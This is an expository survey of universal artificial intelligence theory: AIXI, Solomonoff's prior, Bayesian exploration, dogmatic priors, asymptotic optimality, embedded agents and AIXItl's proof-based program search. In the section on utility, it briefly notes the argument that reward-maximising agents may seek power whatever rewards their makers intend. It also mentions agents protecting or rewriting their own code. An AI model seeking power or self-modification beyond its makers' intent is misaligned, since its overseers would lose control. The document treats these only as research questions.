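# Utility-Maximising Agents in Unknown Environments: The Formal Models, the Problem of Embedding Them in Their World, and What It Means for Self-Modification

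## Background: agents, unknown environments and the line between them

A utility-maximising agent chooses the available action with the highest expected utility. If the agent knows exactly how its world works, this choice is a planning problem, which has a clear mathematical answer but may take enormous computation. The problem is harder when the agent does not know which world it is in and has to find out by acting. The best-known formal model of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assumes unlimited computation and stands outside its world, so nothing that happens there can alter its program. Much of the later theory is about what changes when an agent has neither advantage, and whether such an agent could sensibly rewrite its own code.

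AIXI is built from older theories, which Hutter (2012) lists in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the best behaviour for an agent that knows the world's probabilities. When the agent does not know them, Bayesian statistics replaces them with a weighted average of the probabilities from a set of candidate worlds. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction supplies a very large set of candidates and a rule for weighting them.

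### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and, in reward-based models, a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from the history. An environment $\nu$ is the corresponding rule for percepts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

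A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history $h$. One multiplies the probabilities along the way:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. Most work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The general theory does not make this assumption, and it also allows mistakes that the agent can never undo. An Atari game starts again after a loss, as Leike points out, but a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing more.

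An environment of this kind is active, meaning that its outputs depend on what the agent does. The weather, by contrast, is a passive sequence for a forecaster. Forecasting rain does not change whether it rains, and the forecaster sees the result whatever the forecast was, so they can test every hypothesis about the weather against each day's result. An agent in an active environment sees only what followed the action it took, not what other actions would have led to. This makes acting harder than predicting, even with unlimited computation.

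### Value, mixtures and a worked example

To compare policies one needs a number for each. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount weight $\gamma_k$:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Big]$$

The weights must have a finite sum, because otherwise the totals could be infinite and the agent could not compare them. A common choice is $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, about 99 per cent of the remaining weight lies in the next 44 steps, so the agent in effect plans about that far ahead.

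Reward is only one way to specify an agent's goal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the reward sum with a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history, and define value as expected utility. They do this partly for safety. A reward maximiser arguably has reason to seek power regardless of which rewards its makers give it, so Wyeth and Hutter would like users to be able to specify goals directly.

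None of this yet helps an agent that does not know $\nu$. The Bayesian answer is to start with a class of candidate environments and give each a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. The agent then predicts with the weighted average, the Bayesian mixture $\xi$, and corrects the weights after every percept:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

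A candidate gains weight when it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one. The new weights $w(\nu \mid h_{1:t})$ are called the posterior weights. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest value in $\xi$.

Suppose such an agent has two actions, Left and Right. Left always gives a reward of 0.6. Right always gives 1 in one possible world (the good one) and always gives 0 in the other (the bad one). Each world has prior weight 0.5, and there is no discounting. With one step remaining, the expected reward is 0.6 for Left and 0.5 for Right, so the agent chooses Left.

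With two steps, choosing Left twice is worth 1.2. If the agent tries Right first, it expects 0.5 from that step and then knows which world it is in, because Right gives a reward of 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. In the good world it chooses Right again for 1, and in the bad world it switches to Left for 0.6, so the second step is worth 0.8 on average and the total is 1.3. Trying Right first is now the better plan, even though its rewards haven't changed and include no bonus for exploring. The agent explores because its plan takes into account what it will have learned before it chooses again.

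The result depends on the prior and on the time left. If the good world has prior weight $p$ and $n$ steps remain, trying Right first is the better choice when $p$ exceeds $3/(2n+3)$. This threshold is 0.6 for one step, about 0.43 for two and about 0.13 for ten. An agent with ten steps and $p = 0.1$ therefore goes left every time. It never sees a reward from Right, so its weights never change, even if it is in the good world. Leike notes more generally that Bayes-optimal agents explore when they expect it to be optimal, but in large classes of environments they do not explore everything. Their predictions converge to the truth about the policy they follow, but not necessarily about the actions they never take.

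Traps make the agent even more cautious. Suppose that in the bad world, pressing Right also permanently breaks Left. Trying Right first is then worth 1.0 over two steps, compared with 1.2 for Left, so the agent should not press Right.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

The example had two worlds picked by hand. An agent that knows almost nothing needs a far larger class of worlds and a principle for choosing their weights. Solomonoff's principle was simplicity, measured by program length.

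The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program does much better than listing the flips. Changing the machine shifts the complexity of every string by at most a fixed constant, a standard result stated in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025). The constant can still be large enough to matter when there is little data.

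The universal prior gives each hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Every computable hypothesis gets a positive weight. Solomonoff induction predicts using the Bayesian mixture defined by these weights.

Its main guarantee has a short proof in the case where the true hypothesis $\mu$ generates one definite sequence. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which belongs to $\mu$, so it gives any stretch of the true sequence a probability of at least $w_\mu$, however long the stretch. That probability is also the product of the mixture's step-by-step probabilities for the correct next symbol. If those stayed well below one for ever, the product would sink to zero, and $w_\mu$ forbids this. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $1 - p \le -\ln p$, one gets

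$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(1 - \xi(\text{correct symbol at } t)\big) \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} \;=\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives this bound and a similar one for random sequences, which limits the total expected squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. Solomonoff proved the squared-error version in 1978. If the true law takes 100 bits to write down, the total error over the infinite future is at most about 69, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

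The guarantee is weak for a sequence of 50 symbols when the law behind it takes 100 bits to describe. It also concerns passive prediction, and for an agent that acts, it holds only for the percepts along the agent's own path.

### How far from computable, and what the prior must contain

No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. One difficulty is that some programs print a few symbols and then loop forever. Used as a hypothesis, such a program assigns probabilities to the next few percepts but none to anything later, so its probabilities sum to less than one. This kind of probability assignment is called a semimeasure. The mixture has to include these programs because, as Wyeth and Hutter note, no algorithm can tell which programs will keep producing output.

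One interpretation of the missing probability is that it is the chance that the interaction ends, in effect a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which action 1 yields a reward of 1, while action 2 yields a reward of 2 but has a one-half probability each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has an expected value of 1, while always taking action 2 has an expected value of only 2/3. However, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument for equating the missing probability with a real chance of death.

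Solomonoff's mixture is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below but cannot determine how close the approximation is. The program runs more and more hypotheses for longer and longer, adding each contribution as it appears. The total never decreases, but hypotheses that are still running may add to it later.

Limit computability is a weaker property. It requires only a program whose successive answers eventually converge. The answers may move both up and down, and nothing signals when they have converged. Kolmogorov complexity is limit computable. To approximate it, one runs all programs in parallel and keeps the length of the shortest that has printed $x$ so far. This length will eventually be right, but one can never be sure that it is, because a shorter program may still be running. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes limit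 computability as the highest level of the standard hierarchy of incomputability that an ordinary machine can approximate. An idealised agent has an algorithm that improves with more time only if the agent is limit computable.

The remaining term is grain of truth, which an agent has when its prior gives the true world positive probability. If that probability is zero, the term $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ in the error bound is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In the two-action example, suppose Right pays 0 on the first try and 1 on every later try, a world that neither hypothesis describes. The agent tries Right, sees 0, becomes certain that it is in the bad world and chooses Left from then on. The grain of truth condition becomes a serious problem when the world contains other agents as powerful as the one predicting, although it looks mild for the class of all computable environments.

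### Bounded agents and embedded agents

Real agents differ from this ideal in two ways that are easy to confuse. A bounded agent has limited computing time and memory. An embedded agent is part of its environment, which computes it and can read, change or destroy it. The opposite of an embedded agent is a dualistic one, which is separate from its environment and connected to it only by an action channel and a percept channel.

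Limited computation can increase prediction error more than one might expect. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor that only approximates the ideal mixture, as a trained neural network might. The gap $\eta$ is the predictor's total excess loss in bits, averaged over the worlds in the prior. In a world of complexity $K$, the error bound grows from order $K$ to order $K + \eta 2^{K}$, and for infinitely many worlds, some predictor within the gap has an error of this order. With $K = 20$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the extra term is about 10,000, up to a constant factor.

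Their construction shows why. It takes an opening stretch of data to which the mixture assigns very low probability, and replaces the predictions that follow it with coin flips. This hardly affects the average loss, because the stretch rarely occurs. In the one world where it always occurs, the predictor guesses at random for a very long time. Averaged over worlds according to the prior, the extra error is only of order $\eta$. So a bounded predictor may do well on average and still fail in particular worlds that have low prior probability.

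More computing power reduces that problem but does not address embeddedness. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of the dualistic agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. As Leike observes, the dualistic picture is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, and this helps explain why it is widespread in AI research. It is less accurate for a robot, whose processor is in the same room as the things the robot handles.

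Lewandowski and colleagues make embeddedness precise by treating the agent as a small machine that runs inside a larger computation. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Some cells would hold the agent's inputs, some its outputs and some its internal state, and the same rule would update these cells and the rest of the grid. The agent occupies only a finite patch of the grid, so its world always has more capacity than it does.

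In that setting every embedded agent is also bounded, but in general an agent can have one property without the other. A chess program with one minute per move is bounded but not embedded, because no sequence of legal moves can change its code. Theorists also study embedded agents with unlimited computation, which treat their own behaviour as the output of a program inside the world.

Self-modification, a change that an agent makes to its own program, involves both properties. In the dualistic formulas above, the policy $\pi$ is a fixed function, and the environment receives only a stream of actions. An action labelled "replace my program" would not replace $\pi$, which would still choose the next action whatever percept came back. An action can alter the program only if the program is part of the world.

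An agent has reason to modify itself mainly because its computation is limited. An agent that already computes the best action for every history gains nothing from a faster search or a better rule of thumb, though it might still want to protect its code from damage. Reflective AIXI, a variant of AIXI that can reason about agents like itself, still has unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter say this makes it unclear how the model would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a program builds a better one. A bounded, embedded agent can rewrite itself and has reason to, but it must judge the new program with the same limited computing power it hopes to improve on.

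## AIXI: the optimal agent with unlimited computation

AIXI is a Bayes-optimal agent whose candidate worlds are all the programs that could be producing its percepts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes its choice at step $t$ as a single formula. In the notation of the previous section it is

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\,\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

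Here $m$ is the last step the agent takes into account, $U$ is a universal machine, $q$ is a program for an environment, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of that program in bits. An environment program reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that print $e_1,\dots,e_m$ when they read $a_1,\dots,a_m$. The percepts before step $t$ have already happened, so any program that would have printed something else is excluded, and this is the only learning AIXI does. Turning the weights into probabilities would require dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs, but Hutter omits the division because it changes every action's score by the same factor.

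The formula is easiest to follow from the inside out. For each complete possible future, the last sum gives its weight and the bracket gives its reward. The sum over $e_m$ then averages over the final percept, which the agent does not control, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best final action. Working backwards to the present gives a score for each action the agent could take now. Because the maximum over $a_{t+1}$ comes inside the sum over $e_t$, the agent plans to choose its next action after seeing the next percept, which is why exploring has value. With two actions and two percepts, a 20-step plan already covers $4^{20}$ futures, or about a trillion.

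In the earlier example, Left always gives a reward of 0.6, while Right gives 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far, a 10-bit program for the good world and a 12-bit program for the bad one. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the good world has probability 0.8 and AIXI chooses Right. If the lengths are swapped, the good world has probability 0.2, and AIXI tries Right only when more than six steps remain. A different universal machine could swap the lengths in this way. In 2003 Hutter thought the choice of machine mattered only slightly, and that the horizon $m$ was the one parameter with a real effect. Later versions of AIXI replace $m$ with discount weights.

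### What Hutter proved

The strongest result about AIXI, which carries over from Solomonoff's theory, is that its predictions converge along its own history. Its actions would converge to the best ones only if its errors about actions it does not take also shrank, and Hutter noted that in some relevant environments these errors do not shrink.

There is also no useful bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose one of $N$ actions always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. Any agent has to try the actions in some order, so it makes $N-1$ mistakes in the world where the rewarded action is the last one it tries. Describing such a world takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the number of mistakes is of order $2^{K(\mu)}$. For a world that takes 20 bits to describe, that is about a million mistakes, while the bound on total prediction error in the passive case would be 14.

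Hutter therefore looked for weaker guarantees. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, gives a short proof. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

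$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

No policy can do better than AIXI in some environments without doing worse in others, because its average would then be higher and AIXI already has the highest. The same argument limits trade-offs. If a rival loses value $\Delta$ in only one environment $\lambda$, it can gain at most $\Delta\, w_\lambda/w_\eta$ in another environment $\eta$. Hutter calls this balanced Pareto optimality. The bound is a real restriction when $\eta$ is as simple as $\lambda$, but when $\eta$ takes ten more bits to describe, the factor is 1,024 and the bound restricts very little.

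Self-optimisation is a more demanding property. It requires the agent's average reward per step to approach that of the best policy for the true environment, whichever environment in the class that is. No agent can have this property in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's counterexample has two worlds. In one, a first action of 1 leads to "heaven" (reward 1 for ever) and a first action of 0 leads to "hell" (reward 0 for ever). In the other, the outcomes are swapped. Either first action therefore leads to hell in one of the worlds, where the agent can no longer match the best policy.

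Hutter could still show that the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ is self-optimising in every class where any policy $\tilde\pi$ is. Write $V^*_\nu$ for the best possible value in $\nu$. Then

$$w_\mu\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big)$$

The first step holds because every term in the sum is non-negative, and the second because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value. If the per-step shortfall of $\tilde\pi$ goes to zero in every environment, so does the right-hand side, and therefore so does the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$. The theorem covers bandit problems (repeated choices among slot machines with unknown odds) and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action and the agent can always get back to any state.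 The theorem gives no such guarantee for AIXI, because it applies to an agent whose mixture contains only environments from that class, while AIXI's prior covers all computable environments.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its value across all environments, with the universal prior as the weights:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

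The measure treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the scores also lie in that range. AIXI has the highest score by construction, because the score is the quantity it maximises. "AIXI is the most intelligent agent" is therefore close to a definition, and its significance depends on whether the measure is a good one.

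Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a lookup table can get arbitrarily close to the top score by copying AIXI's actions until discounting makes later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9, a table covering the first 44 steps scores within 0.01 of AIXI, even if it repeats one fixed action for ever afterwards. Nobody could compute the table's entries, but the measure gives it almost the same score as an agent that keeps learning.

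### Why AIXI can stop exploring

A natural minimum requirement is that an agent eventually does well, however badly it starts. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this requirement. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap $V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu$, measured at each step along the policy's own history, goes to zero in every environment $\mu$ in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to zero in every such environment, which allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare.

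Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over those environments.

The same mechanism appears in a much smaller class of worlds. Left always gives a reward of 0.5. Right gives 0 until step $k$ and 1 from then on, with one world for each $k$ and one more in which Right always gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. In a world where Right has started to give 1, trying it gains at most 5 over always choosing Left (10 instead of 5). Each try loses 0.5 if Right always gives 0. So once the total probability of the worlds in which Right might still give 1 falls below $1/11$, every plan that includes Right has a lower expected discounted reward than always choosing Left.

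That point must come if the agent keeps trying Right. Each failed attempt rules out the worlds in which Right would have been rewarded by then. The prior weights have a finite sum, so the total weight on the remaining values of $k$ shrinks towards zero, while the world in which Right is never rewarded keeps its weight. The agent therefore tries Right only finitely many times. If the true $k$ comes after the last attempt, the agent goes left for ever and gets half the reward it could have had. This can happen even though its prior includes the true world, as the grain of truth condition requires.

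Lattimore and Hutter found that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable deterministic environments, at least when the discount function is computable. In their proof, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". They then construct a second environment that looks the same to this agent, but in which a long enough run of "down" after that point leads to a reward of 1 for ever. Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting ($\gamma_k = \gamma^k$) if the agent also explores in bursts, but it is impossible for some discount functions that make the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age, such as $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$.

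### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's result does not show how badly AIXI can behave before it stops exploring. Leike and Hutter showed that, for some choices of universal machine, AIXI can behave almost arbitrarily badly from the first step.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure. Now mix the two:

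$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in the class keeps a positive weight. The weights do not sum to one, which a semimeasure allows. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components make identical predictions, so their posterior weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

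Departing from $\pi$ has value 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value in the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ has value $V^\pi_\xi$, and as long as this exceeds $\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one that $\pi$ prescribes. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent keeps following a policy from which it expects 0.02, even if a far better one is available. Because it believes that departing leads to hell, it never departs and never finds out that this belief is false.

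Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, an AIXI with this prior does the same and earns an average of 1/3 per bit, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception, because a threat about the future doesn't affect its choices.

This result is so damaging because a small change to the machine is enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, programs for the original machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. A change of this size adds about 5 to the bound on Solomonoff induction's total prediction error over the whole future, but it can determine what AIXI does for ever.

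The Legg-Hutter measure also depends on the choice of universal machine. An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another machine, and every computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum for some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the machine, but it is trivial. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of environments that AIXI considers, and Leike extended the proof to the class of computable environments. If some policy $\tilde\pi$ were at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one, the two would choose different actions after some history. There is an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 for ever if the agent takes the action $\pi$ would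 take, and 0 for ever otherwise. In that environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which is a contradiction. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since it needs only one finite history and one action. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that acts at random.

One could object that the dogmatic machine is contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that it should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Requiring a machine to be easy to simulate on a standard reference machine leaves the same problem of how to choose the reference machine. The objection has some force because the theorem does not show that AIXI would behave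 badly on an ordinary machine, but the theorem does rule out any guarantee of good behaviour that holds for every machine. Orseau's result does not depend on a contrived machine.

### Agents that keep exploring

Both failures come from too little exploration. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adds more by using Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights and follows the best policy for that environment. After one effective horizon, a period long enough to contain nearly all the discount weight, it draws again.

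In the class where Right starts to give reward at step $k$, the true world keeps at least its prior weight until the agent tests it, so Thompson sampling eventually draws it and tries Right. More generally, Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment of a countable class. The agent is still not strongly asymptotically optimal, because in some classes it makes tests that lose reward infinitely often, although they become ever less likely.

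Other agents reach similar guarantees in different ways:

- BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds to a Bayesian agent phases in which it seeks as much information as possible. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon does not grow too fast.
- Optimistic agents act as if the most favourable plausible environment were the true one. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, cover finite and compact classes.
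- Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that with a bounded horizon its value approaches the optimum with probability one in all computable probabilistic environments. Leike and colleagues had left open whether any agent could do this.

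Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when nothing is irreversible. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, an agent chooses among 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.95, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always plays the first machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 worthless machines on average before it finds the one that pays 1. It then gains an extra 0.05 per step, but so late that discounting makes the gain worth almost nothing when valued from the start.

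These guarantees can be harmful where mistakes are irreversible. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation. In an inescapable trap, all actions are equally bad, so an agent that walked into the trap counts as optimal from then on. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it contains "hidden treasure". When Right might permanently break Left, the Bayes-optimal agent of the previous section didn't press Right, but an agent with one of these guarantees must eventually press it.

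Regret, which does count such losses, is the total undiscounted reward that an agent is expected to lose over $m$ steps compared with the best policy for the true environment. If regret grows more slowly than $m$, the average loss per step goes to zero. Leike and colleagues proved that regret grows this slowly for Thompson sampling under mild conditions on the discount function and one strong condition on the environment, recoverability. Recoverability means that an agent can follow even the worst policy for a long time, then switch to the best one and regain almost all the value it would otherwise have had. Without some such condition, no general result is possible, as the heaven-and-hell example shows. Exploration thus removes the influence of a bad prior only by giving up the caution that a good prior would have supplied. Leike and Hutter end their paper by asking what a good criterion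 of optimality would be, and none of the later guarantees provides one for environments with traps.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which, unlike the agents so far, keeps no model of the environment. AIQI predicts only its own return, the discounted reward it will collect after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

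AIQI's predictor is a Bayesian mixture, like AIXI's, but over rules for predicting returns. It learns from past returns, and a return over the next $H$ steps is not known until those steps are over. AIQI therefore inserts past returns into its history only every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$, and keeps a separate predictor for each position in the $N$-step cycle. It rounds each return down to a multiple of $1/M$.

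Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, the gap between AIQI's value and the optimum eventually stays within any chosen tolerance, with probability one. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the settings $\tau = 0.001$, $M = 1000$, $H = 66$ and $N = 104$ satisfy their conditions. The proof requires a grain of truth, a condition that is harder to satisfy for AIQI than for AIXI because the correct rule for predicting AIQI's returns depends on AIQI's own policy, which in turn depends on the predictor. Kim and Lee satisfy it with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that consult the oracle.

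AIXI is self-optimising wherever any policy is, even if another policy produced the history so far. AIQI can fail to be self-optimising when it takes over from another policy, because its predictor may have learned how well actions turn out when the old policy chooses the later actions. AIQI also still faces the problem of traps. It never stops taking random actions, so if an irreversible action stays available, it will almost surely take it.

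### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI is uncomputable because it uses Solomonoff's mixture, which is itself uncomputable. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not even limit computable, so no algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses at its next action that is certain to settle on the right one. But Wyeth and Hutter note that an agent whose value is always within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is limit computable.

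The difference comes from ties between actions. An algorithm can produce estimates of each action's value that converge, but if two actions are exactly or very nearly equal in value, the order of their estimates may keep changing. An agent that tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by, say, $\varepsilon/2$. Since the estimates converge, it changes its choice only finitely many times.

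Some of AIXI's uncomputability is unavoidable. Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. A computable environment can simulate any such policy and give a reward of 1 when the agent acts differently from the simulation and 0 when it acts the same. The policy then always gets 0, while the best policy always gets 1. Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, limits the agent's computation time and program length, and is meant only to do at least as well as other agents within those limits.

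### From reward to utility

In Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based version of AIXI, the utility function $u$ gives a non-negative number to every history, finite or infinite. This definition covers Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which aim to be surprised by what they observe.

Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Discounted reward has this property. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and receives $1 - 1/t$ if it does so at step $t$ and 0 if it never does. Pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. The utility is discontinuous because a history with a very late press has utility near 1, while a history with no press has utility 0, even though the two agree until the press. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal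 policy always exists when $u$ is continuous.

Defining utility over whole histories also requires deciding how to treat hypotheses that may stop making predictions, so that their probabilities for the next observation sum to less than one. If the missing probability is a chance of death, histories that end must be assigned utilities too. Wyeth and Hutter explore treating it instead as ignorance about how the history continues. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and evaluates its policy by the worst case. This evaluation uses the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities.

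When rewards are non-negative and can be zero, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation gives zero reward, as death does. Otherwise they can disagree. In Wyeth and Hutter's example from the previous section, action 1 gives reward 1, and action 2 gives reward 2 but ends the interaction half the time. Always taking action 2 was worth $2/3$, less than the 1 from always taking action 1. Since 1 and 2 are the only rewards, the worst continuation under the ignorance reading still gives 1 at every step. This raises the value of always taking action 2 by $2/3$ to $4/3$, so the agent now prefers action 2.

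The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If the utility function is continuous and lower semicomputable, so is the optimal value, which a program can approximate from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards may be negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that not knowing what comes next does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

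## AIXItl and bounded optimality: the agent with limited time and memory

AIXItl, Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI, takes its name from two limits, a computing time $t$ per step and a program length $l$. (In this section $t$ always means this time limit, and $k$ numbers the steps.)

AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, searches through agent programs, so any planning shortcut that fits into $l$ bits is among the candidates. Hutter also considered keeping AIXI's formula and limiting its mixture to environment programs of at most $l$ bits that respond within time $t$, but he found this useless in practice. Such an agent still plans by going through every possible future, and it has up to $2^l$ worlds to consider, so it takes about $2^l$ times as long as an agent that plans by brute force in one known world. In chess, the extra time guarantees only that it plays at least as well as a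 brute-force searcher, which lacks the shortcuts that good chess programs use and plays very poorly at any reasonable speed.

### How AIXItl chooses an action

Each candidate program $p$ reads the history and outputs an action together with a number $w_k$, its claimed value, which is an estimate of the total reward it will collect from then on. Choosing the program with the highest claim would be pointless if programs could claim anything. AIXItl therefore accepts a program only if there is a proof that its claims are never too high. Hutter calls this condition VA, for "valid approximation":

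$$\mathrm{VA}(p):\qquad w_k \le V^{p}_{\xi}(h_{<k})\quad\text{for every step } k \text{ and every history } h_{<k}$$

Here $V^p_\xi$ is the value of $p$ in AIXI's universal mixture. The algorithm has one stage that it runs once and a loop that it repeats for ever:

1. Before the first step, go through all strings of up to $n$ bits and check which of them are proofs, in some fixed formal system, of VA$(p)$ for some program $p$.
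2. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are at most $l$ bits long.
3. At each step, run every kept program on the history for time $t$. A program that has not answered by then gets a claim of 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept and return to stage 3.

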